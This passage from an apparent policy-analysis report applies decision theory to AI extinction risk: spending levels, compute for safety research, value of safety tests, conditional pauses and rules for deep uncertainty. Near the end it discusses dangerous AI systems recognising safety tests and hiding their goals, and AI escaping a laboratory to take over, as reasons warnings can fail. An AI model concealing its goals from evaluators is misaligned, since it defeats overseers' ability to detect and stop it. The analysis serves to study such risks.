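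The best measure can depend on the government's goal. If the government has 10 units to spend and wants to remove as much risk as possible, it should fund research. If it insists on a risk of at most 3 percent, research alone is not enough, because it lowers the risk only to 6 percent. Relinquishment meets that target, at a cost of 500 units. Cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't help the government choose between these goals.

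The government could also reduce the risk to 3 percent by combining research with another measure. If it required confinement that halves the chance of a decisive advantage, the risk would be 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3 percent. This combination is cheaper than relinquishment if confinement costs less than 490. The government could instead combine research with a partial restriction that lowers the chance of building from 80 to 40 percent. If the cost of a restriction is proportional to how much it lowers that chance, this one costs 333, for a total of 343 with research.

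### What the cost per point leaves out

How much a measure lowers the risk depends on which other measures are in place, because the factors multiply. Research lowers the risk by 6 percentage points if nobody relinquishes, but by only 1.5 if relinquishment has already lowered it to 3 percent. A government that has already funded research pays 500 for the further 4.5-point reduction from relinquishment.

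A measure can also change several factors at once. Under a ban, the people still building superintelligence would probably work in secret, out of reach of review boards and most safety researchers. If that raised the chance of unsafe goals from 50 to 80 percent, relinquishment would also miss the target, leaving a risk of 4.8 percent.

A more basic difficulty is that most of the 500 units of cost for relinquishment would be benefits of AI that people never receive, and valuing those benefits is nearly as hard as valuing extinction. Cost-effectiveness analysis works best for measures whose costs are mainly money and staff time. One example is legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems, which Romanosky and colleagues suggest governments could provide in the near term.

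### How much to spend

After finding the cheapest protection, decision makers must still choose how much of it to buy. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The virus carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from the virus. Jones admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

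The rest of the case starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. This calculation leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, defend this choice for advice to democratic governments, because giving future generations full weight would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

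Jones then adds the effect of spending on the risk. If a country spends x, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−ax)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and a measures how well the spending works. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger comes after ten years. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each of those years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

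| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

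### A check on these results

The recommended shares of GDP are too high for the inputs. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. The recommended policy, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, costs about $134,000 per person. That is more than the $100,000 Jones gives as the value of removing the whole risk, and the policy removes only a third of the risk.

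The reason seems to be a mismatch of time periods. The model values a life in years of consumption, but it counts only one year of the consumption people give up, instead of ten. If it counts all ten years, the best spending in the baseline case is zero.

Spending 1 percent of GDP on safety research can still be worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.5 percent, under the baseline assumptions about effectiveness. Over ten years, the spending costs $8,500 per person, so it has to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points to break even. In the baseline, it would lower a 1 percent risk by only 0.03 points, but a 5 percent risk by 0.17 points, about twice what is needed. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, so by their estimates the spending would be justified. In an interview with Stanford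 GSB (2026), Jones said that people would be willing to take economically large actions even against a 1 percent risk. Spending 1 percent of GDP against that risk would be justified only if research were more effective than the baseline assumes.

### Starting from the cost

An analyst can also use the same arithmetic to calculate how well a programme would have to work to justify its cost, rather than guessing how well it does work. RAND describes an October 2025 report as exploring what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. If a programme costs C and would help prevent an event that does damage D, it breaks even when it lowers the event's probability by C/D.

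The table applies this to a national programme that costs $10 billion.

| Event | Damage | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large disaster | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| Economic crisis | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| Death of everyone in the United States, at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 points |

The test in the last row seems very easy to pass, which makes it less useful. Almost any programme might lower the probability of extinction by three in a million, and nobody could observe whether it had. A government comparing ten proposals would probably find that all ten passed. The test in the first row is harder to pass and easier to check against experience.

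Preventing smaller incidents can also justify spending if there are enough of them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) cites scenarios he and David Frelinger published in 2025, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. To break even, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent ten incidents that each cost $1 billion. Jackson expects frequent incidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

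If Jackson is right, resilience becomes a serious alternative to safety research. Research makes incidents rarer, while resilience, such as backup systems and recovery plans, makes each one less damaging. A $10 billion programme that halved the damage from every incident would pay for itself if the incidents would otherwise have cost $20 billion in total, even if it prevented none of them. He thinks resilient countries could overtake countries that developed advanced AI first, because they would keep more of its benefits. But recovery plans can't help after extinction, so the balance between research and resilience depends on which events a government is most worried about.

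### Where the computing power should come from

Safety research requires money and AI chips, which a company could otherwise use to serve customers or build more capable models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks which of these other uses should be reduced to free chips for safety research. The laboratory in the model starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. As in Gan's other models, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to lower that chance without depriving customers of more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get in those 18 months, or about two months' worth.

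If customers give up the computing power for additional safety research, capability research stays on schedule. The regulator can then raise safety research's share of computing power to 14.8 percent throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The best plan that uses the same budget early lowers it to 51 percent. That plan starts with more than a third of the computing power in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through. It works better because early discoveries protect against every later danger and because customers lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the early plan lowers it to 14 percent.

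Moving computing power from capability research to safety research delays each advance, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it. Per unit of computing power moved, this reduces the total hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers. But it also makes customers wait longer for the finished system. How much they lose by waiting depends on how many of capability research's chips could serve customers once that research is done. If all of them could, the customers' share of computing power would rise from 45 to 95 percent, and a month's wait would be a large loss. If none could, the share would stay at 45 percent and the loss would be much smaller. Customers are the better source of extra safety computing power if their share would end up above 63.5 percent, and capability research is the better source if it would end up below that.

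This threshold depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% |
| Customers can lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power | 97.4% |
| Extra services lose value faster for customers | 239.9% |
| Extra services lose value more slowly | 42.9% |

If the threshold is above 100 percent, capability research is the cheaper source whatever happens to the chips afterwards. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users and some safety work, but Gan concludes from this figure that extra safety research should come from slowing capability work.

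When safety research is done matters more than where the money for it comes from, at least for a small budget. Doing the research earlier lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 7 percentage points. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

Gan also considers a regulator who has to fix the three shares before knowing which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. In some, research is less productive or its results stop applying to stronger models, and in others safety work also speeds up capability research. Regret is the gap between the chance of catastrophe under the chosen shares and the lowest chance available to someone who had known the truth. The regulator chooses the shares that keep the worst-case regret as small as possible. For the ten possibilities in which safety work doesn't speed up capability research, the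 regret is at most 0.15 percentage points. In the other three, it can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed chips. Safety work that speeds up capability research reduces the plan's burden on customers, and a regulator who had known this would have used the extra room for more safety research.

In this model, uncertainty about the productivity of safety research has little effect on how much of it to do, but a large effect on how safe people end up. If the research is unproductive, yields results that carry over poorly, and also speeds up capability, the same shares leave a 98 percent chance of catastrophe.

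### How much protection research buys

Every comparison so far relies on a guess about how much safety research lowers the risk, and this is probably the weakest input. Gan again sets it to match the AI Futures Project's figure of 40 percent after a 12-month pause, which means that a month of safety work at the original 5 percent share must remove about 8 percent of all later hazard. This roughly corresponds to k = 1 in the delay calculations, ten times the speed used in the main example there. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research to allow more time for safety work would by itself increase the risk.

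More computing power may not help much either. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because the company learns from models already in use, and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Doubling that share then speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan notes that a real test would have to measure how much particular safety work lowers the estimated hazard, which publications and test scores don't measure. Companies can't yet measure even the amount of safety work precisely. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety, based on approximate labels for a single week.

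A company that measured safety research only by the computing power it used would also fail to notice when the research achieved less than expected. If the research in the small tree had only half its intended effect, it would remove 3 points of risk instead of 6. It would still be far more cost-effective than relinquishment, and it would remain more cost-effective until its effect fell to 3 percent of the original estimate.

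Barrett and Baum warn that some research could even increase the risk, and that supporters need to know which research would do so. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of unsafe goals only from 50 to 45 percent, but its discoveries also make AI more capable and raise the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence from 80 to 90 percent. The risk then rises slightly, from 12 to 12.15 percent, so the research would not be cost-effective at any price.

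### Precise results from uncertain inputs

A fault tree can make guesses look like measurements. Suppose each probability estimate in the small tree could be off by up to 20 percentage points in either direction. The risk then ranges from 2 percent, with all four probabilities at their lowest, to 39 percent, with all four at their highest. An analyst might run a Monte Carlo simulation, as Jones did, drawing every input at random many times and averaging the results. If all values in the range are equally likely and the draws are independent, 10 million runs give an average of 12.00 percent, accurate to a few thousandths of a percentage point. The extra runs make the average more precise but add no information about superintelligence.

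Treating the four inputs as independent is a strong assumption, because if AI is hard to control, it might also be hard to deter. If the inputs were equally likely to be all at their highest or all at their lowest, the average risk would be 21 percent.

The structure of the tree can matter even more. Barrett and Baum note that treating all values as equally likely, a common way to represent ignorance, gives results that depend on this structure. Someone who knows nothing about whether an AI's goals would be unsafe might treat every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages 50 percent. The pathways model splits this condition in two: people fail to make the goals safe, and the AI doesn't make them safe by itself. Someone equally ignorant about both parts would get 50 percent for each and 25 percent for the two together. Splitting the condition would by itself cut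 the calculated risk from 12 to 6 percent, as much as safety research was supposed to achieve.

Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including stable goals and openness to later correction. They don't know whether any one of these would be enough or developers need all four, so they mark the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability. If each measure has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 6 percent if one is enough and 94 percent if all four are needed. An average of the two would be close to 50 percent, far from either figure. Research that lowered each measure's chance of failure to 40 percent would cut the overall chance by more than half in the first case, but by only about 7 percent in the second.

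Averaging experts' estimates can hide the same kind of disagreement. If one expert says 20 percent and another says 80 percent because they have different theories of how AI works, the average of 50 percent reflects neither theory. Barrett and Baum suggest sometimes keeping such estimates separate. They also suggest asking AI specialists which steps the tree should contain and asking technology forecasters how long those steps usually take. The tree, they add, should include intermediate steps that people can check as events unfold.

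This uncertainty affects some results less than it affects the total risk. In the small tree, research removes half of the risk and relinquishment removes three quarters, so research is 33 times as cost-effective as relinquishment whether the risk is 2 percent or 39 percent. But whether research is enough to bring the risk to 3 percent or lower depends on which of those figures is closer to the truth.

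## What is it worth to learn more before choosing?

Before choosing, the government in the worked example could pay researchers to find out how hard safety is, or wait for evidence to appear. Decision analysts can put a value on that evidence before anyone collects it.

### Knowing for certain

Suppose the government could learn before choosing whether safety is easy or hard. It would develop now if safety is easy, for 100 points, and relinquish if safety is hard, for 50. It doesn't yet know which it will learn, so its expected score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. Without the information, the best it can do is pause, for 65. The difference of 15 points is the expected value of perfect information:

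EVPI = Σ P(sᵢ) × (best score in sᵢ) − expected utility of the best option without the information

A government that knew the truth would never pause in this example. The pause wins only because it does tolerably well in both cases.

The information is worth the same 15 points to any government that puts the probability that safety is hard between 30 and 70 percent. Outside that range its value falls, reaching 5 points at 10 or 90 percent, because a confident government will probably just learn that it was right.

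Barrett and Baum treat this value as an upper limit on what to spend on reducing uncertainty, since no research can do better than perfect information. It doesn't predict how much a particular project will reveal. They also mention the expected value of including uncertainty, which measures the gain from taking uncertainty into account. A government that planned only for the more likely case would develop now and get 60. If it weighed both cases, it would pause and get 65, a gain of 5 points before any research.

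### A test that makes mistakes

Real evidence is usually imperfect. Suppose researchers have a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether safety is easy or hard. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Alarm | All clear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | 12% | 48% |
| Safety is hard | 32% | 8% |

After an alarm, the probability that safety is hard is 32/44, or 73 percent, just above the 70 percent at which relinquishment becomes the best option. After an all clear, the probability is 8/56, or 14 percent, and the government develops now. The expected score with the test is 0.44 × 50 + 0.48 × 100 = 70, which is 5 points more than pausing without it. If the delay from running the test would lower the expected score by more than 5 points, the government should skip the test and pause.

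A less accurate test can be worth nothing.

| Accuracy | After an all clear | After an alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Pause | Pause | 0 |
| 70% | Develop now | Pause | 2.1 |
| 80% | Develop now | Relinquish | 5 |
| 90% | Develop now | Relinquish | 10 |
| 100% | Develop now | Relinquish | 15 |

The 60 percent test moves the probability that safety is hard from 40 percent to either 50 or 31 percent, depending on the result. But the pause is best at both figures, so the government would do the same thing either way.

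The same applies to research on the scores. Suppose a pause when safety is easy scores either 80 or 90, with equal probability, instead of 85. Learning the true score would change the expected utility of the pause to 62 or 68. Both are above 60, so the government would pause either way, and the research has no value for this decision. It could still be valuable to a government with other options, such as a shorter pause.

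### Information that saves money

These values depend on the scores for catastrophe and success, which are among the hardest inputs to agree on. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* summarises a 2017 paper in which Barrett avoids this problem by using cost-effectiveness, so that information is valuable because it lowers the cost of reaching a fixed reduction in risk. Barrett's examples are asteroids and nuclear war, but the small fault tree used earlier for safety research can show how the idea would apply to AI.

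In that tree the risk is 12 percent. Suppose a government insists on being certain to halve it. Safety research would do so at a cost of 10 units if it works, but there is now a 50 percent chance that it has no effect. A partial restriction on building superintelligence would certainly halve the risk, at a cost of 333 units. A government that can't tell whether the research works must therefore choose the restriction. If it could find out in advance, it would choose the research half the time and the restriction half the time, at an average cost of about 172 units. The information is therefore worth about 162 units.

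The value of the information depends on the goal. If the government insisted on reducing the risk to 3 percent, it would need full relinquishment, which costs 500 units, unless it knew that the research worked. It could then combine research with the partial restriction for 343 units. With this goal, the same information would save only about 78 units, because the government has to pay for a restriction either way.

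### Keeping a choice open

Information that arrives after a decision is useful only if the decision maker can still change course. The extra value a choice has because it leaves room to change course is called its option value.

When safety is hard, the pause has a 41 percent chance of success, worth 85 points, and otherwise ends in catastrophe. If the government could tell at the end of the pause whether the researchers had succeeded, it could relinquish for 50 points when they hadn't. The pause would then be worth about 64 points when safety is hard, and its expected utility would rise from 65 to about 77, so the option to relinquish later is worth almost 12 points.

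Launching leaves no such option in the example, because a catastrophe is permanent. If developers could detect the danger and shut the system down in half of the hard cases, leaving the world no worse off than under relinquishment, the value of developing now would rise from 60 to 70. Developing now would then be better than the original pause, but not better than a pause that the government can turn into relinquishment.

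*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes the same trade-off for technologies that people can't easily withdraw. Holding back today preserves the option of stopping if bad news comes later, but it delays the benefits if the news is good.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

How much caution this justifies depends on the source of the new information. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that speeds up growth in many sectors but might cause a disaster, and society gradually learns whether it will. After a disaster, according to a summary quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), some sectors may be unable to return to the old, safe technology. In the model, the best policy is usually to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. Private firms don't follow this path if they bear only part of the damage.

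Their most surprising result is that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly when it is growing faster. This happens when the damage from a disaster would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, so that faster growth increases the potential damage as well as the benefits.

Joshua Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, they learn nothing by delaying, and the best policy is generally to adopt AI faster. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

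An invented example shows how much depends on this one assumption. A technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, using it everywhere is worth 10 points a year for ten years. If it is harmful, using it everywhere does lasting damage of 60 points and no good. Using it in a tenth of the economy does a tenth of the good or the damage. As soon as the government knows whether the technology is safe, it either adopts it everywhere or stops using it.

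| Choice in the first year | Truth emerges after a year anyway | Truth emerges only after a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 72 | 63.6 |
| Use it in a tenth of the economy | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Use it everywhere | 68 | 68 |

Waiting is slightly better than a trial if the truth about the technology will emerge with time, even without use. If only use reveals it, waiting just postpones the trial by a year and is even worse than adopting the technology everywhere at once. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* states that the case for pausing AI depends on being able to learn about the harms during the pause.

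The trial does well here because a small trial can do only a little damage. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. It is reasonable to assume that a trial's damage will stay small when the risk is misinformation or lost jobs, but not when a system could escape from a laboratory and take over. Suppose the damage is 500 points and a trial could cause all of it. If time reveals the truth, waiting is still worth 72 points. If only using the technology reveals it, every way of using the technology has a negative expected value, and the government should never use it. *Economic Policy* applies Acemoglu and Lensman's argument specifically to non-existential risks, and exempts people who are "really worried" from the advice to push forward.

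Advanced AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study theory and existing models during a pause, but some problems may appear only in more capable systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds in one model and note that a technology's side effects may also take time to appear after people start using it. They recommend a cap on speed that changes as evidence comes in.

Those who first learn about a technology's risks may also not share what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the laboratories best placed to learn about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing developers for expected harm doesn't solve this, because the regulator can't observe what each developer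 believes about the risk. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a trial in a "sandbox", a controlled setting. After a trial, the regulator would release or withdraw the system based on what it learned.

### Bostrom's model of safety tests

The stopping rule for delays gives a launch date that the government can fix in advance. Elsewhere in his paper on timing, Bostrom replaces that date with a plan that depends on test results.

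When advanced AI first exists, nobody in the model knows how dangerous it is. The chance that a launch would be catastrophic starts at one of seven levels (1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent), each equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test. If the risk at that moment is r, the system fails the test with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r. The government then updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. After a pass, the new probability of level i is

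πᵢ′ = πᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σ πⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

where πᵢ is its probability before the test and rᵢ is the current risk at that level. After a failure, r takes the place of 1 − r.

The seven risk levels average 50 percent, and safety work has reduced that to 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. One result can therefore change the estimate a lot, but the test is much better at identifying very risky systems than at comparing fairly safe ones. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times out of ten, so a pass is weak evidence about which of the two it is.

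Bostrom calculates the best plan by working backwards from the end, choosing at each point whether to launch or wait. He compares it with the best fixed pause for a government that has the same initial beliefs but no tests. Four of his eight scenarios appear here. Launch times count from the moment advanced AI exists. The percentage in each scenario is the yearly fall in risk during any period before advanced AI exists, and again after the early burst of safety progress.

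| Scenario | Average launch without tests | Average launch with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exists now, 5% a year | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| AI exists now, 10% a year | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| AI arrives in 5 years, 10% a year | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
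| AI arrives in 20 years, 10% a year | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing doesn't always mean more delay or less risk. In the second scenario, the government launches two years earlier on average and accepts slightly more risk, because it no longer has to delay a system that keeps passing. In the last scenario, 20 years of work have already lowered the average risk to about 6 percent before the first test, so the results rarely change the decision.

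The overall averages combine waits of very different lengths. In the first scenario, the government waits 1.4 years on average if the starting risk was really 1 percent, 4.9 years if it was 50 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. A fixed pause would be the same length in all three cases.

Bostrom attributes the small gains in utility to the tests' infrequency and low sensitivity, among other assumptions. At the first scenario's rates of progress, the first three tests come after about two, seven and 20 months, and the fourth after six years. He notes that real tests could also guide safety research.

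### Pausing when a warning comes

A government could write a simple plan of this kind into law as a conditional pause. Development would continue until a specified event, such as a model demonstrating dangerous capabilities in a test, and then stop until developers showed that the danger was under control.

In the worked example, suppose the government develops now unless the 80 percent accurate test raises an alarm, in which case it pauses. This is worth

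0.48 × 100 + 0.12 × 85 + 0.32 × 35 = 69.4

which is better than pausing at once, for 65. The plan also lets researchers work with more capable models before the pause begins. It may attract more support too, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will be can still agree to stop if it proves dangerous, and nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

The main drawbacks are that developers may try to game the condition and that it may be met too late. A more sensitive trigger can make a late pause less likely. If it raised an alarm in 95 percent of hard cases but also in half of the easy ones, the chance of continuing despite real danger would fall from 8 to 2 percent, while the plan's value would drop only slightly, to 68.8.

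### Building the capacity to act

A conditional pause is useful only if somebody can tell when the condition has been met and enforce the pause. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare for such decisions now while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that its risks and benefits are deeply uncertain, that it will need some government oversight, and that building the necessary institutions takes years.

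Most of their proposals would give governments more information or make it easier to act on it:

- Companies would report safety results and security measures to the government, and publish less sensitive information.
- The law would protect employees who report serious risks, even if their employer has broken no law.
- Regulators would be able to update definitions. A vetoed California bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system.
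- Governments would test models, hire more experts and help companies protect their models from theft.

The running example gives a rough value for such capacity. If the government follows through on an alarm with probability a, and otherwise lets development continue, the conditional pause is worth 60 + 9.4a points. Raising a from 50 to 80 percent adds 2.8 points, and better tests would add more.

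Winter and Bullock go much further and say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that a programme with a 95 percent chance of being useless would still be justified because the stakes are so high. Like a break-even test against extinction, this argument would justify almost any proposal. A government with limited staff and attention still has to decide which information is most likely to change what it does.

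They also want to avoid early regulation because rules are hard to undo once people have adapted to them. Acemoglu and Lensman instead recommend caution about the technology, because it may be hard to undo too. Letting development continue can also close off options. For example, if companies publish the weights of a model that later proves dangerous, even a well-staffed agency can't recall the copies.

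Another objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that most of the measures they propose only gather information or add expertise. This is a fair answer for whistleblower protection, but less so for the off switch that Barnett and Scher want governments to build, because the switch would keep a much more drastic option open.

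### When warnings fail

All of these plans need a warning that comes in time. If the 80 percent test instead caught fewer than 49 percent of the hard cases, with the same rate of false alarms, the conditional pause would be worth less than pausing at once. If countries need two years to negotiate a pause and the danger arrives one year after the alarm, the alarm comes too late to help, and they should have started negotiating before the alarm.

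A dangerous system might also pass the test by recognising it and, as Haggstrom warns, hiding its goals. Suppose this halves the share of hard cases that the test catches, from 80 to 40 percent. If the government knows this, it will pause whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If it still trusts the test, it gets only 63.8 points from the conditional pause, which is worse than having no test.

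Bostrom's model also has this weakness, because it assumes that riskier systems fail tests more often. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests, a series of passes could lead the government to launch systems it should have held back.

Bostrom says that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision makers are willing and able to respond to the results. They may not be, since an alarm could come just when a system promises large profits or a lead over a rival country, and people can dispute a single failed test. With the 80 percent test, the conditional pause is better than pausing at once only if the government would actually pause after an alarm at least 53 percent of the time. However, a government too weak to pause after an alarm might also fail to pause at once.

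Smaller failures can add up. If the test catches 60 percent of hard cases and the government always responds, the conditional pause is worth 66.6. It is worth the same if the test catches 80 percent and the government responds 70 percent of the time. If the test catches 60 percent and the government responds 70 percent of the time, it is worth 64.6, and the government would do better to pause now if it can.

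## How can one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

The government in the worked example puts the probability that safety is hard at 40 percent. A real government would need a source for that number, and published estimates vary so widely that they support opposite policies.

### Three estimates of the danger

Gan cites three estimates of the risk from advanced AI. The highest, 75 percent, which Gan's own models use, comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is the chance that AI irreversibly takes over if developers go at full speed from AI that can do all coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost all cognitive work. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figure only as an example. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI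 would take over by 2100. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites gave medians of 5 and 10 percent for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 75 percent estimate is conditional on nobody slowing down. Samotsvety's estimate covers most of a century, but it includes the possibility that nobody builds dangerous AI or that governments restrain it. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 25 percent, and the chance that nobody builds such AI by 2100 at one in three, must put the risk at 37.5 percent if somebody does build it. The two lower estimates are also three or four years old, which is a long time in this field.

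In the worked example, developing now ends in catastrophe whenever safety is hard, so the probability that safety is hard, p, is also the risk of catastrophe from developing now. The government would relinquish if p were 75 percent and develop now if it were 25, 10 or 5 percent. It would not pause at any of these values, but a pause can be best at a weighted average of them. If the government gives weight w to 75 percent and the remaining weight to 10 percent, its overall probability is 0.10 + 0.65w, and a pause is best for any w between 31 and 92 percent.

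Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Several decision rules can still be used, because they don't require probabilities.

### Rules that need no probability

Under maximin, a rule proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, the decision maker picks the option whose worst possible score is highest. The worst scores are 0 for developing now, 35 for the pause and 50 for relinquishment, so the government chooses relinquishment.

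Savage's minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same circumstances. Gan's regulator used this rule to divide up computing power.

| Option | Regret if safety is easy | Regret if safety is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Pause | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Relinquish | 50 | 0 | 50 |

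By this rule the government pauses.

Both rules can lead to strange choices. If the pause scored 99 when safety is easy and 49 when it is hard, a government that followed maximin would still relinquish for a guaranteed score of 50, even if it were almost sure that safety was easy.

Minimax regret can make a choice depend on an option that the decision maker rejects. Suppose a fourth option scores 40 if safety is easy and 90 if it is hard. This raises the best possible score in the hard case to 90, so the pause's largest regret rises from 15 to 55, while relinquishment's stays at 50 and the new option's is 60. The government therefore switches from pausing to relinquishing because of an option it doesn't take. These scores are contrived, but under expected utility, adding an option never reorders the existing ones, whatever the scores.

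Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores, with weight α on the best. Developing now gets 100α, the pause 35 + 50α and relinquishment 50, so the pause is best when α is between 0.3 and 0.7. In this table, the formulas would be the same if α were the probability that safety is easy, but α instead measures the government's optimism, which evidence about AI cannot determine.

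The oldest rule, usually credited to Laplace, treats all possibilities as equally likely. With each at 50 percent, the pause scores highest, at 60 points. But an analyst who split "hard" into three kinds of difficulty would raise its probability to 75 percent, and the government would then choose to relinquish.

### Searching for failures

Robust decision making, a method from RAND, uses computers to examine far more than two possibilities. Analysts usually start with a plan and ask when it would fail:

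1. They list the objectives, the options and the uncertain quantities, and build a model that connects them.
2. They run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. They repair the plan, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an action to take when it appears.
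5. They test the repaired plan again and show decision makers the remaining trade-offs.

In an early application, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. Taxes alone did best in futures where new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise, combining them with subsidies did better.

A small version for the running example needs only two uncertain quantities. The first is p, which takes eight values from 5 to 75 percent. The second is the chance that researchers succeed during a pause if safety is hard, which takes seven values from 10 to 70 percent. As before, a pause scores 85 if they succeed and 0 if they don't. Combining the values of the two quantities gives 56 futures. An option passes in a future if its expected utility is within 10 points of the best of the first three options below. The last two rows of the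 table are repaired versions of the pause.

| Option | Futures in which it passes |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 34 |
| Pause | 44 |
| Relinquish | 18 |
| Pause, then relinquish if the research has failed | 49 |
| Pause only after an alarm, then relinquish if the research has failed | 56 |

The plain pause fails in 12 futures. In nine of them, safety is probably easy, so the delay achieves little. In the other three, safety is probably hard and the research rarely works. If the government can relinquish at the end of an unsuccessful pause, the policy no longer fails in those three or in two of the nine. In the remaining seven, p is 5 percent, and the government can avoid failure by continuing development unless a test raises an alarm.

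The last row assumes that the test is right 80 percent of the time, so the next round should vary this accuracy too. If dangerous systems learn to recognise the test and it catches only 40 percent of hard cases, the final plan fails in five of the 56 futures. In all five, safety is probably hard and research has at least a 60 percent chance of success, so the plain pause would do much better. The analyst would then look for another repair, such as a second kind of test.

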